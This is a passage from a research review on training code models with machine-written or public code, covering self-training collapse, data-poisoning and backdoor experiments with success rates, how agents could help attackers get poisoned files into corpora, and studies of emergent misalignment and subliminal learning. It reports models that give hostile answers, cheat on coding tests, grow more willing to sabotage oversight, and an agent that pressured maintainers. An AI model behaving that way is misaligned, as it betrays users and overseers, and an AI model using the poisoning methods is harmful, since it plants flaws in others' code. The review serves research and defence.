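Every model ended well below its starting score under every rule. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did worst without selection, falling from 0.372 to 0.043 on HumanEval+. It lost an even larger share of its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems, dropping from 0.238 to 0.01 or lower under every rule.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs checks from outside the model. Their best evidence is that the compile check raised the share of executable programs in the training data. In Qwen's fifth round, 89.8% of the programs that passed the check counted as executable, compared with 33.4% of the unselected programs.

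The team also broke down the errors in 500 programs from a longer run with the compile check. Only 11.4% ran without an error, while 78.0% stopped because Python could not import a module. The team's looser pass rate counts both groups, and the 89.8% seems to use the same measure, so "executable" probably overstates how many programs ran. The test machine may have lacked common libraries, or the model may have invented some of the module names. The paper does not separate the two causes.

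### How far to trust the ranking

The benchmark scores support the case for outside checks much less than the shares of executable code do. Self-scoring, which should fail according to the theory, gave the highest final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. Song and colleagues reply that its results on MBPP+ were weaker and erratic, and it never finished first there. But training without any selection gave the highest final MBPP+ score for StarCoder2 and Code Llama, and with the compile check each model ended with less than half the score it reached without selection.

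They also report that the models rated their own programs more highly as their benchmark results fell. This fits the theory only loosely, because self-scoring always discarded three quarters of the programs rather than accepting them all. Self-scoring would fail if its ranking became unrelated to correctness, but the HumanEval+ results suggest that the two were still somewhat related.

Much of the ranking of selection methods is probably noise, since each score appears to come from a single training run. Song and colleagues describe drawing 200 answers per problem, yet every HumanEval+ score in their detailed results is a whole number of problems out of 164, which suggests that only one answer per problem counted. If so, Qwen solved 61 problems at the start. After four rounds it solved 14 with self-scoring, 22 with the compile check and 21 without selection. After five rounds it solved 20,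 16 and 7. The average score over all five rounds was higher without selection (0.135) than with self-scoring (0.120) or the compile check (0.112).

The results of a test with deliberately corrupted checks also make the differences between rules hard to interpret. With the compile check intact, the model kept 23% of its original score on HumanEval, the version of the benchmark with fewer tests per problem. It kept 4% when the team reversed 5% of the check's decisions, but 26% when they reversed 20%, although more mistakes should not help. The overall decline is too large to dismiss in the same way.

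Qwen's MBPP+ score fell from 0.582 to 0.045 after a single round with the compile check, too early for errors that build up over generations to be the cause. The fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the drop, since thousands of steps on 5,000 programs from a fixed set of prompts could make a model worse at other tasks, whether people or machines wrote the programs.

Song and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is fine-tuning the same models in the same way on human-written code. In the closest test, they added 250 fresh, verified programs to each round, about 5% of the total. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% for execution-filtered training without the fresh programs. Either that was too little fresh data to help, or the decline depended less on who wrote the code than is assumed in the experiment's design.

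A second experiment ran for longer but measured less. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 50,000 Python samples. They had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated this for ten generations without selecting among the outputs. They used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's code. The average perplexity and its spread both rose, so the code drifted further from what the first model would have written.

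Evertz and colleagues plausibly interpret this as degradation, but they report no pass rates, and an improbable program can still be correct. The starting data also appear to have been machine-written, since the data set's name, "self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k", refers to solutions that a StarCoder2 model wrote and that passed an execution check. If so, the experiment uses tested synthetic code as its standard of quality and shows how far untested output drifts from it.

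### Keeping the old data

In both experiments, each round's output replaced the previous training set. Corpus builders do not replace their data this way. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, calls the assumption of replacement highly unrealistic, because existing data stays on the internet after a model is trained. Old human-written code remains available, and machine-written code accumulates beside it.

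Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories. The next model trained either on the new set alone or on the new set plus all the earlier ones. The error on unseen stories kept rising when each new set replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the sets accumulated. The larger amount of data explained only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

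They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to noisy measurements. Each round adds T data points with noise variance σ², and the model has d weights to estimate. The first model's expected error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After n rounds of replacement, the error is n × E. After n rounds of accumulation, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each round's data replace the previous round's, each model has all of its predecessor's error plus its own. When the data accumulate instead, the data from round n make up only 1/n of the training set, so their noise moves the weights only 1/n as far. The error is a squared distance, so round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

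For comparison, the last column of this table shows what the error would have been if every round had supplied new real measurements instead of synthetic ones.

| Rounds | Replacement | Accumulation | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 E | 1.00 E | 1.00 E |
| 5 | 5.00 E | 1.46 E | 0.20 E |
| 10 | 10.00 E | 1.55 E | 0.10 E |

That column explains part of the disagreement about collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models generally suffer more when the two kinds of data differ significantly. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask instead whether the error stays bounded. It does after ten rounds of accumulation,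 but it is about fifteen times what real data would have given. This is reassuring to anyone who fears that models will become useless, but it doesn't support the hope that machine-written code would replace human code as a source of progress.

The bound also depends on certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for a broad family of statistical models, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside its assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. According to research cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), regularly adding new real data protects better than keeping old data alone.

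Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested text, molecules and images but no code, and neither code experiment tested accumulation. Applying the theory to code models is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since the argument does not depend on what the data represent.

### What this means for a public corpus

The effect on a real corpus depends on how much machine-written code it contains. Suppose a builder has 95,000 human-written programs, 80% of them correct, and adds 5,000 from the model in the earlier example, which gets 40% right. The correct share of the corpus falls to 78%. If the 5,000 have first passed the unit tests, it falls only to 79.8%. If half the corpus were machine-written, untested programs would lower the correct share to 60% and tested ones to 78%. Testing matters far more when the machine-written share is large, and current shares are uncertain.

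People also select public code in ways that the experiments leave out and that no single model determines. A programmer usually runs a function before she commits it, and asks the model to try again if the function fails. Her tasks come from her own work, so they vary more than a fixed set of prompts. The code also comes from several companies' models, and a mistake that is common in one model's code may not appear in the others'.

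But the selection is uneven. Many pull requests from agents are merged by the same people who started them, with no sign of a review, and some repositories contain code that nobody has ever run. None of these studies measures r for public code, so it is unknown whether the selection is closer to the unit tests or to the lenient reviewer in the example.

### Synthetic code that developers choose

Developers who deliberately train on synthetic code report higher scores on the same benchmark where scores fell in the self-training loop. The synthetic exercises of Tu and colleagues and the Qwen Team's rewritten web pages, both described earlier, each raised EvalPlus scores by more than eight percentage points. Song and colleagues also list older successes, such as Magicoder, in which GPT wrote programming problems based on fragments of real code. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those problems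 reached 70.7% on HumanEval.

These projects differ from the failed loop in at least two ways. GPT was better at programming than the model that learned from it, so its exercises contained knowledge the student lacked. In the failed loop, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B learned only from its own output. Magicoder's problems also drew their variety from real code that people had written for many purposes, whereas Song and colleagues used the same prompts every time.

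The quality of the check also matters. SelfCodeAlign trained a model on its own answers but checked them by running the code. The Qwen Team also used execution to check its records of agents at work and the tasks it built from real pull requests. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, round after round, and developers rely on it to improve coding ability, so self-training cannot be harmful in itself. The Qwen Team adds a strict acceptance rule and problems from outside the model.

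The reported gains should be treated with caution, partly because they come from the developers themselves. Synthetic exercises also tend to be short, self-contained problems like those in EvalPlus, so the benchmark may overstate how much training on them helps with ordinary software. Each result covers one generation of synthetic data rather than a series of five or ten.

### The limits of a good test

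Filtering with an imperfect verifier can improve a model only so far. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated training with such a verifier, again in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth, which may be somewhat off, and accepts only data points close enough to that estimate. Filtering can improve the model at first by removing noise, but over many rounds the model moves towards the verifier's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

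The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the model's digits degraded badly. Yi and colleagues did not test code, but there the counterpart of the verifier's mistaken estimate is any error that the tests do not cover.

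The earlier unit-test example shows how such errors could accumulate. After the first selection, 76% of the accepted programs are correct, and the other 24% contain errors that the tests miss. Suppose that in each later round, imperfect training spoils 10% of the correct programs, the tests catch 80% of the new errors, and the wrong programs that passed before keep passing. The tests then accept about 94% or 95% of the programs in each round, but the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to 73% after one more round and 60% after five.

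A developer who watched only the pass rate would see nothing wrong. New tests from outside the loop would expose some of the hidden errors, which is one advantage of taking tasks from real pull requests. In public repositories, an agent may write the tests along with the code. If it has misunderstood the task, both can contain the same mistake, and the program will pass a later check that runs those tests.

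## Deliberate poisoning of code models

Tests that check whether a program works miss many security flaws. A program that encrypts files with an outdated method still gives the expected results, so it can pass the execution checks that model developers use to select training data. An attacker could exploit this by publishing many examples of the flaw and waiting for model developers to collect them. If the attack works, the next model reproduces the flaw in code it generates for programmers who have never seen the attacker's examples.

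### What the attacker and the developer control

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the developer trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training and gives the victim a finished model. An attacker who can only post on public sites can use only data poisoning.

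An attacker can publish code and web pages, open pull requests and buy stars for repositories, but the model's developer selects and filters the data and does all the training. The attacker usually knows little about these choices, although Fendley and colleagues note that many published attacks assume she knows the training procedure and can test her attack in advance. She also cannot edit what programmers later type, so she needs a trigger that occurs naturally in their work or that she can plant where an agent will read it.

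Researchers judge an attack mainly by its success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when a test input contains the trigger. They repeat the test without the trigger, because people would soon notice a model that misbehaved all the time. They also compare the model's ordinary performance with that of an unpoisoned model, though side effects could also appear elsewhere, such as in its behavior outside coding. An attack is efficient if it needs little poisoned data, and persistent if it survives later training.

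Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers take one answer per prompt, while others take k answers and count a success if at least one of them shows the attacker's behaviour. If each answer has a chance p of doing so, the second rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 32, the reported success rate would be 81%.

### Insecure suggestions in early completion models

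In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two models that complete a programmer's current line. One used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and the other copied Pythia, a model Microsoft had built into its code editor. The training data came from 2,800 of the most-starred Python repositories on GitHub.

The team picked three security decisions that programmers often make in a single line: the mode of encryption, the version of the protocol for a secure connection, and the number of rounds of processing that turn a password into an encryption key. For each decision, they added the insecure choice to ordinary files, usually 800 of them. The files had to be valid Python but did not have to work, since nobody would run them. The team then trained new models on the original data and the poisoned files.

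The table gives the share of test cases in which the insecure option was the model's first suggestion, before and after poisoning.

| Security decision | GPT-2 model | Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Connection protocol | 2.2% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 39.5% |
| Password rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | Not tested |

The unpoisoned GPT-2 model already listed the insecure option among its top five suggestions in 91% to 100% of cases, because programmers make these mistakes in real code. The attack mostly moved an option the model already suggested to the top of the list, which is probably easier than training it to suggest something new.

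Schuster and colleagues also tried to mislead only the programmers of one chosen project. Their poisoned files paired the insecure option with text typical of that project, and further files paired the secure option with other text. With the GPT-2 model, the insecure option came first in 38% to 50% of cases in the chosen projects, but also in 22% to 25% of cases elsewhere. With the Pythia model, the insecure connection protocol came first in 96.7% of cases in the chosen projects and 11.7% elsewhere, but the attack on encryption suggestions failed again.

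Poisoning barely changed the GPT-2 models' overall accuracy. The correct completion was among the poisoned models' top five suggestions in 92.6% to 92.9% of ordinary cases, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. A narrower test showed some damage that the overall score did not reveal. When the team asked for other settings from the same encryption module, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 60% to 50% on average, and for the connection module it fell from 41% to 29%.

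These models were tiny by current standards and had no later training that might have removed the effect. The team put the poisoned files straight into the training set, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a developer would exclude those files when selecting training data.

### When the attacker supplies the model

Later researchers looked for triggers that programmers would supply without noticing. In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's existing code. Many teams format their code automatically, so the attacker does not have to insert the trigger.

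This attack requires much more control than Schuster and colleagues assumed. The attacker fine-tunes an open model herself and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, so this is model poisoning. Tran and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. They first trained it to tell different styles apart, using more than 100,000 real scripts. They then trained a separate version for each of five security weaknesses, on 13,638 to 32,706 examples, half of them poisoned.

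The next table shows the share of completions of real scripts that contained the weakness, using only scripts where it could plausibly occur. The last two columns show how many percentage points each poisoned version lost on the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

| Weakness | Original model, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger | HumanEval loss | MBPP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
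| Unchecked input | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Input that runs as a system command | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Scripts injected into web pages | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Commands injected into a database query | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 11.6 | 8.5 |

On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the success rate ranged from 1.0% for database queries to 83.2% for web pages. The program CodeQL both selected the vulnerable training examples and graded the results, so some of the measured successes may be patterns that CodeQL flags but an attacker could not use.

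The paper's abstract reports a performance drop of less than 5% for the version with unchecked input, but that version lost more than five points on both tests. The average loss across all five versions and both tests was 6.8 points. Someone comparing a poisoned version with the original might notice such a loss, although many harmless fine-tuned models also get worse at some tasks.

Half of each final training set was poisoned, so these success rates are a poor guide to what a few poisoned files in a public corpus could do. In a more relevant preliminary experiment, Tran and colleagues combined the style examples and the poisoned set in a single round of training, and the model behaved much like the original. They attribute this to the imbalance between poisoned and other examples. If the data sets were the same size as the final ones, poisoned examples would have made up roughly 6% to 12%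 of that mixture, or several thousand in all.

### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers have usually reported the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They found that poisoned samples can escape code scanners.

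If an attack needs the same share of poisoned data for larger models, it soon becomes impractical. In a corpus of 900 billion tokens, about the size of The Stack v2, 0.2% is 1.8 billion tokens. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the attacker must get more than a million of them through every filter. If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the size of the corpus does not matter.

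| Corpus | 0.2% of the tokens | 250 documents of 1,680 tokens, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 24 million | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 520 million | 0.00016% |
| 900 billion tokens | 1.8 billion | 0.00005% |
| 4.9 trillion tokens (The Stack v3's training set) | 9.8 billion | 0.000009% |

The document length comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string of characters.

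The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned data in an existing model's training, this time teaching it to switch from English to German. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned chat models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

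In the main comparison, the larger models had more parameters as well as more data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. The team varied the amount of data at a fixed model size only for the two smallest models, and only by a factor of four. A corpus of 900 billion tokens is about 3.5 times the largest one they tested. The results are good evidence against a fixed percentage, but they do not prove that 250 documents would be enough for any model.

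### What the 250 documents show about insecure code

Gibberish is unusually easy to teach because the model does not need to understand what comes before the trigger, and any incoherent output counts as success. To suggest insecure code, the model has to write a plausible program and put the flaw in the right place. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to create. It chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it directly after pretraining, but can measure insecure code reliably only after fine-tuning a model to program.

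Clean examples may also weaken the effect of poisoned ones. When the trigger is a string that almost never occurs elsewhere, 250 poisoned documents can supply nearly everything the model learns about it. If the attacker instead wants the model to choose an insecure setting whenever a programmer encrypts a file, the corpus may contain 10,000 clean examples that involve the same choice. The 250 poisoned documents are then only about 2.4% of the relevant examples. That is the share that matters in this case, and it could fall as the corpus grows.

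Wang and colleagues, whose poisoned Java function appeared earlier, ran the closest test on a code task of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. They fine-tuned three small models to summarise Java functions and tried to make them give a fixed, misleading summary when a trigger was present. They chose 20 poisoned functions because half the repositories in their data set contributed at least 20 functions, so a single repository could supply that many.

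With the simplest trigger, 20 poisoned functions among as many as 300,000 produced success rates above 60% on two of the models. The attack never worked on the third model at these data sizes. With the full set of 454,451 functions, success on the first two fell to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and trigger. Wang and colleagues present this as a successful backdoor, but it is also clear evidence that more clean data can weaken an attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

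They also found that the poisoned share of the training data does not, by itself, reliably predict whether an attack works. A share of 0.01% had no effect in a set of 10,000 functions, where it meant one poisoned function, but worked in a set of 200,000, where it meant 20.

Training settings also made a large difference. With 0.1% of the functions poisoned, the average success rate fell from over 80% when the model learned from one function at a time to under 5% when it learned from 32 at once. One likely reason is that clean examples in the same step dilute the effect of a poisoned one. The models also saw every example up to ten times, which helped the attack at first. But with one model and trigger, success fell from over 90% after the fourth pass to about 25% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the poisoned functions instead of learning the general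 pattern. Repeating a corpus five times, as in the training on The Stack v2, may therefore not strengthen a backdoor fivefold.

The experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training settings. The 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, and 20 functions were close to the minimum for a false summary. In the preliminary experiment by Tran and colleagues, even thousands of examples were too few for a subtle trigger when the training mixture was wrong. The number needed to make a large code model write insecure code is unknown, but it would be unwise to assume that a growing corpus makes the attack proportionally harder.

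### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Most of these attacks happened during fine-tuning, often as the last step before the test. A poisoned file in a public repository would usually enter the training data during pretraining or mid-training. The developer would then train the model further on instructions, human preferences and coding tasks, and any of these could weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. This suggests that poison in mid-training could be more dangerous than the same amount early in pretraining, because less clean data follows it. They did not test this on a code model.

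Later training may remove a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. Experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one in models with up to 8 billion parameters, through fine-tuning data about when to refuse a request. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. A round of clean preference training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, then deactivated the backdoor. However, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which poison making up only 0.01% to 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that survived fine-tuning and preference training.

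The most complete test so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

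The study tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
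| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training barely changed the results for the largest model. With ordinary text as the trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

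Allowing 32 attempts per prompt may make the attack look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts would mean a chance of about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. The average chances per attempt are higher if some prompts are much more susceptible than others. Even an 8% chance would be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

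Hu and colleagues report that the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded when they cut the poison to 0.0005% of the training text. This was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, their result does not show whether success depends on the poison's share of that text or on its absolute amount.

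The two outcomes may differ because the clean training covered different things. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the backdoor and the preference data both concerned harmful requests, so the clean examples directly trained the model against the backdoored behaviour. Hu and colleagues used safety preferences from the same source, but their backdoor concerned computer commands. Their reinforcement learning involved commands, but not the trigger. If this explanation is right, an insecure coding habit could survive training that rewards programs for passing tests, provided the tests do not check for the flaw.

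These findings give less reason to expect that ordinary later training will remove the effects of a poisoned corpus. They do not show how often those effects would survive in commercial code models, which are much larger and receive far more later training. Hu and colleagues also trained on web text and tested a harmful command rather than insecure code. The experiment still missing is to pretrain a model on a code corpus with a few hundred poisoned files, give it realistic later training and then check the security of the programs it writes.

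### From the laboratory to public repositories

None of these experiments involved a deployed code model that someone had poisoned through public repositories. The researchers either added the poison to their own training data or fine-tuned the model themselves. A real attack could still have happened undetected, because a successful backdoor would leave the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and most companies keep their training data secret.

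An insecure suggestion does not prove an attack. The clean GPT-2 model of Schuster and colleagues sometimes put an obsolete protocol first because programmers had used it. To prove an attack, an investigator would need to find the suspect files, show that the developer had trained on them and demonstrate that the model behaves differently when the trigger is present. Ideally, she would also train a comparison model without the files. Outsiders could attempt all of this if the training corpus were open. Without access to the corpus, they could still scan the model for signs of poisoning, as in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), but they could not trace a backdoor to a repository.

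Some future poisoning may come from people who do not want to harm users. *Train in Vain* (2026) proposes altering code so that it still works but spoils the training of models whose developers use it without permission. Code owners who did this would have an advantage over most attackers, because their projects might already be popular enough for model developers to collect.

### What an AI agent adds to a human attacker

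If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, one person could write them without help. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by how hard it is to get their material into a training corpus, and that knowing the required number helps them little. An agent would therefore be less useful for writing poisoned files than for overcoming the low odds of their being selected.

If an attacker needs n poisoned documents in the corpus, and each has a chance q of passing the developer's selection, she has to publish about n/q. For 250 documents and a chance of 1%, that is 25,000. A person could produce that many only by copying, and near-duplicate removal would discard most of the copies. An agent could write 25,000 documents that differ in wording and subject. Hu and colleagues already used a language model to write their poisoned documents, for variety. *Trojan Horse* (2026)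 describes an automated process that turned 136 ordinary repositories into 384 poisoned ones, though the attack targets agents that read a repository, not models that train on it.

Agents could also influence q. An agent could maintain useful projects for months, answer users' questions and contribute sound corrections before adding anything harmful. It could also put pressure on maintainers, as an agent did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and repeat the attempt across many projects at little cost. This would make it easier to poison popular repositories, which model developers are more likely to collect for training.

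An attacker who used an agent would still not know which files the developer had kept or whether later training would erase their effect, and she might have to wait months for a new model to test the attack. She could rehearse on small open models, but the results would be only a rough guide to how the attack would work on a commercial one.

Agents that work inside a company could have much more influence. The Qwen Team, for example, has agents build the environments in which its models learn to program. An attacker who gained control of such an agent could alter tasks and tests directly, late in training, without having to get poisoned files into a public crawl. None of these experiments covers that case, and the success rates for poisoned public files would be a poor guide to it.

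## How code data can change a model's conduct outside coding

Bad code in the training data can make a model a worse or less secure programmer, and in some experiments training on code also changed how a model answered questions unrelated to programming. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns to write insecure code starts giving hostile or dangerous answers in ordinary conversation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data never mention those traits. If either happened with public code, a misaligned agent (one that acts against the wishes of its developers and users) could pass on harmful behavior as well as programming mistakes to models trained on its code.

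### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, expand on a result they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which a user asks for code and the assistant replies, without comment, with a program that contains a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's function also lets everyone on the computer read, change and run the copy.

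The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. The team also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a killer. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

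A model trained on secure answers to the same tasks did not change in this way. In the most informative control, the team kept the insecure programs but had the users ask for them, for instance to teach a class about security. The model trained on this version stayed well behaved on the eight questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the code. Supplying a flawed program is hostile when the flaws are hidden from a user who didn't ask for them.

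Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control with questions worded like the training requests, including a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time. A legitimate purpose in the training data seems to weaken the effect a great deal, but does not always remove it.

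### Replications and failures

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance also produced it, and led to more misalignment than insecure code did. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when it rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure programs. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. That result may matter more to developers, because they train agents on tasks with imperfect tests.

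Other replications found smaller effects or none. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% for the untouched model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Its own experiments suggest that larger models are more susceptible, and that models that behave better at the start deteriorate more.

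Some of this variation comes from how researchers ask the questions. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python text, the rate rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A rate of 0% on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has not changed.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model learned about such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad code makes them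 more prominent because a malicious character would plausibly write it. The model would then also adopt the character's other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a reason why misbehavior learned in a narrow task spreads to others. A model can learn to misbehave only in that task, but misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution.

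Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. The same bad content caused about half as much misalignment on average when they presented it as code instead of advice. The internal change from training on insecure code bore almost no resemblance to the change from training on bad medical advice.

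If Li and colleagues are right, training on insecure code mainly worsens a model's conduct in conversations that resemble coding. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would then have less reason to worry than users of coding agents, whose requests nearly all resemble coding.

### Traits that pass through code

Unlike emergent misalignment, subliminal learning does not require visibly bad examples. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and demonstrated it mostly with lists of numbers. In a typical experiment, a researcher tells a "teacher" model to love cats and has it continue number sequences. The researcher discards every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tunes a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

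Code can also pass a preference from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model that preferred cats and was given programming prompts. The researchers removed every answer containing the word "cat" and had another model look for subtler references, but a student model trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. They traced it to a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding this vector to a student that had not been trained on the answers produced the preference, and removing it from the trained student eliminated it.

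In the original theory, this works because teacher and student start from the same base model, with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. The code it writes depends on a + b, and its stated preference for cats depends on b alone. Raising b to 1.2 produces a teacher whose sum is 2.2 instead of 2. A student starts from the original weights and is trained on the teacher's code until its sum is also 2.2. Training changes both weights equally, because they affect the sum equally, so each ends at 1.1. Because b has risen, the student now states a stronger preference for cats, although it was trained only on code.

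In a different base model, the liking might depend on a − b. The same training would then raise both weights equally and leave the liking unchanged.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the teacher's change to the shared weights, and let J be the matrix that says how much each output responds to each weight. For small changes, the outputs of teacher and student differ by JΔ. A training step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and the part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

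ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This can never be negative. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) states that a small enough step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different J, and the argument does not establish that its changes align with Δ.

### Does the base model have to be the same?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small open models, mostly of 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned student models on number sequences and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

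| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
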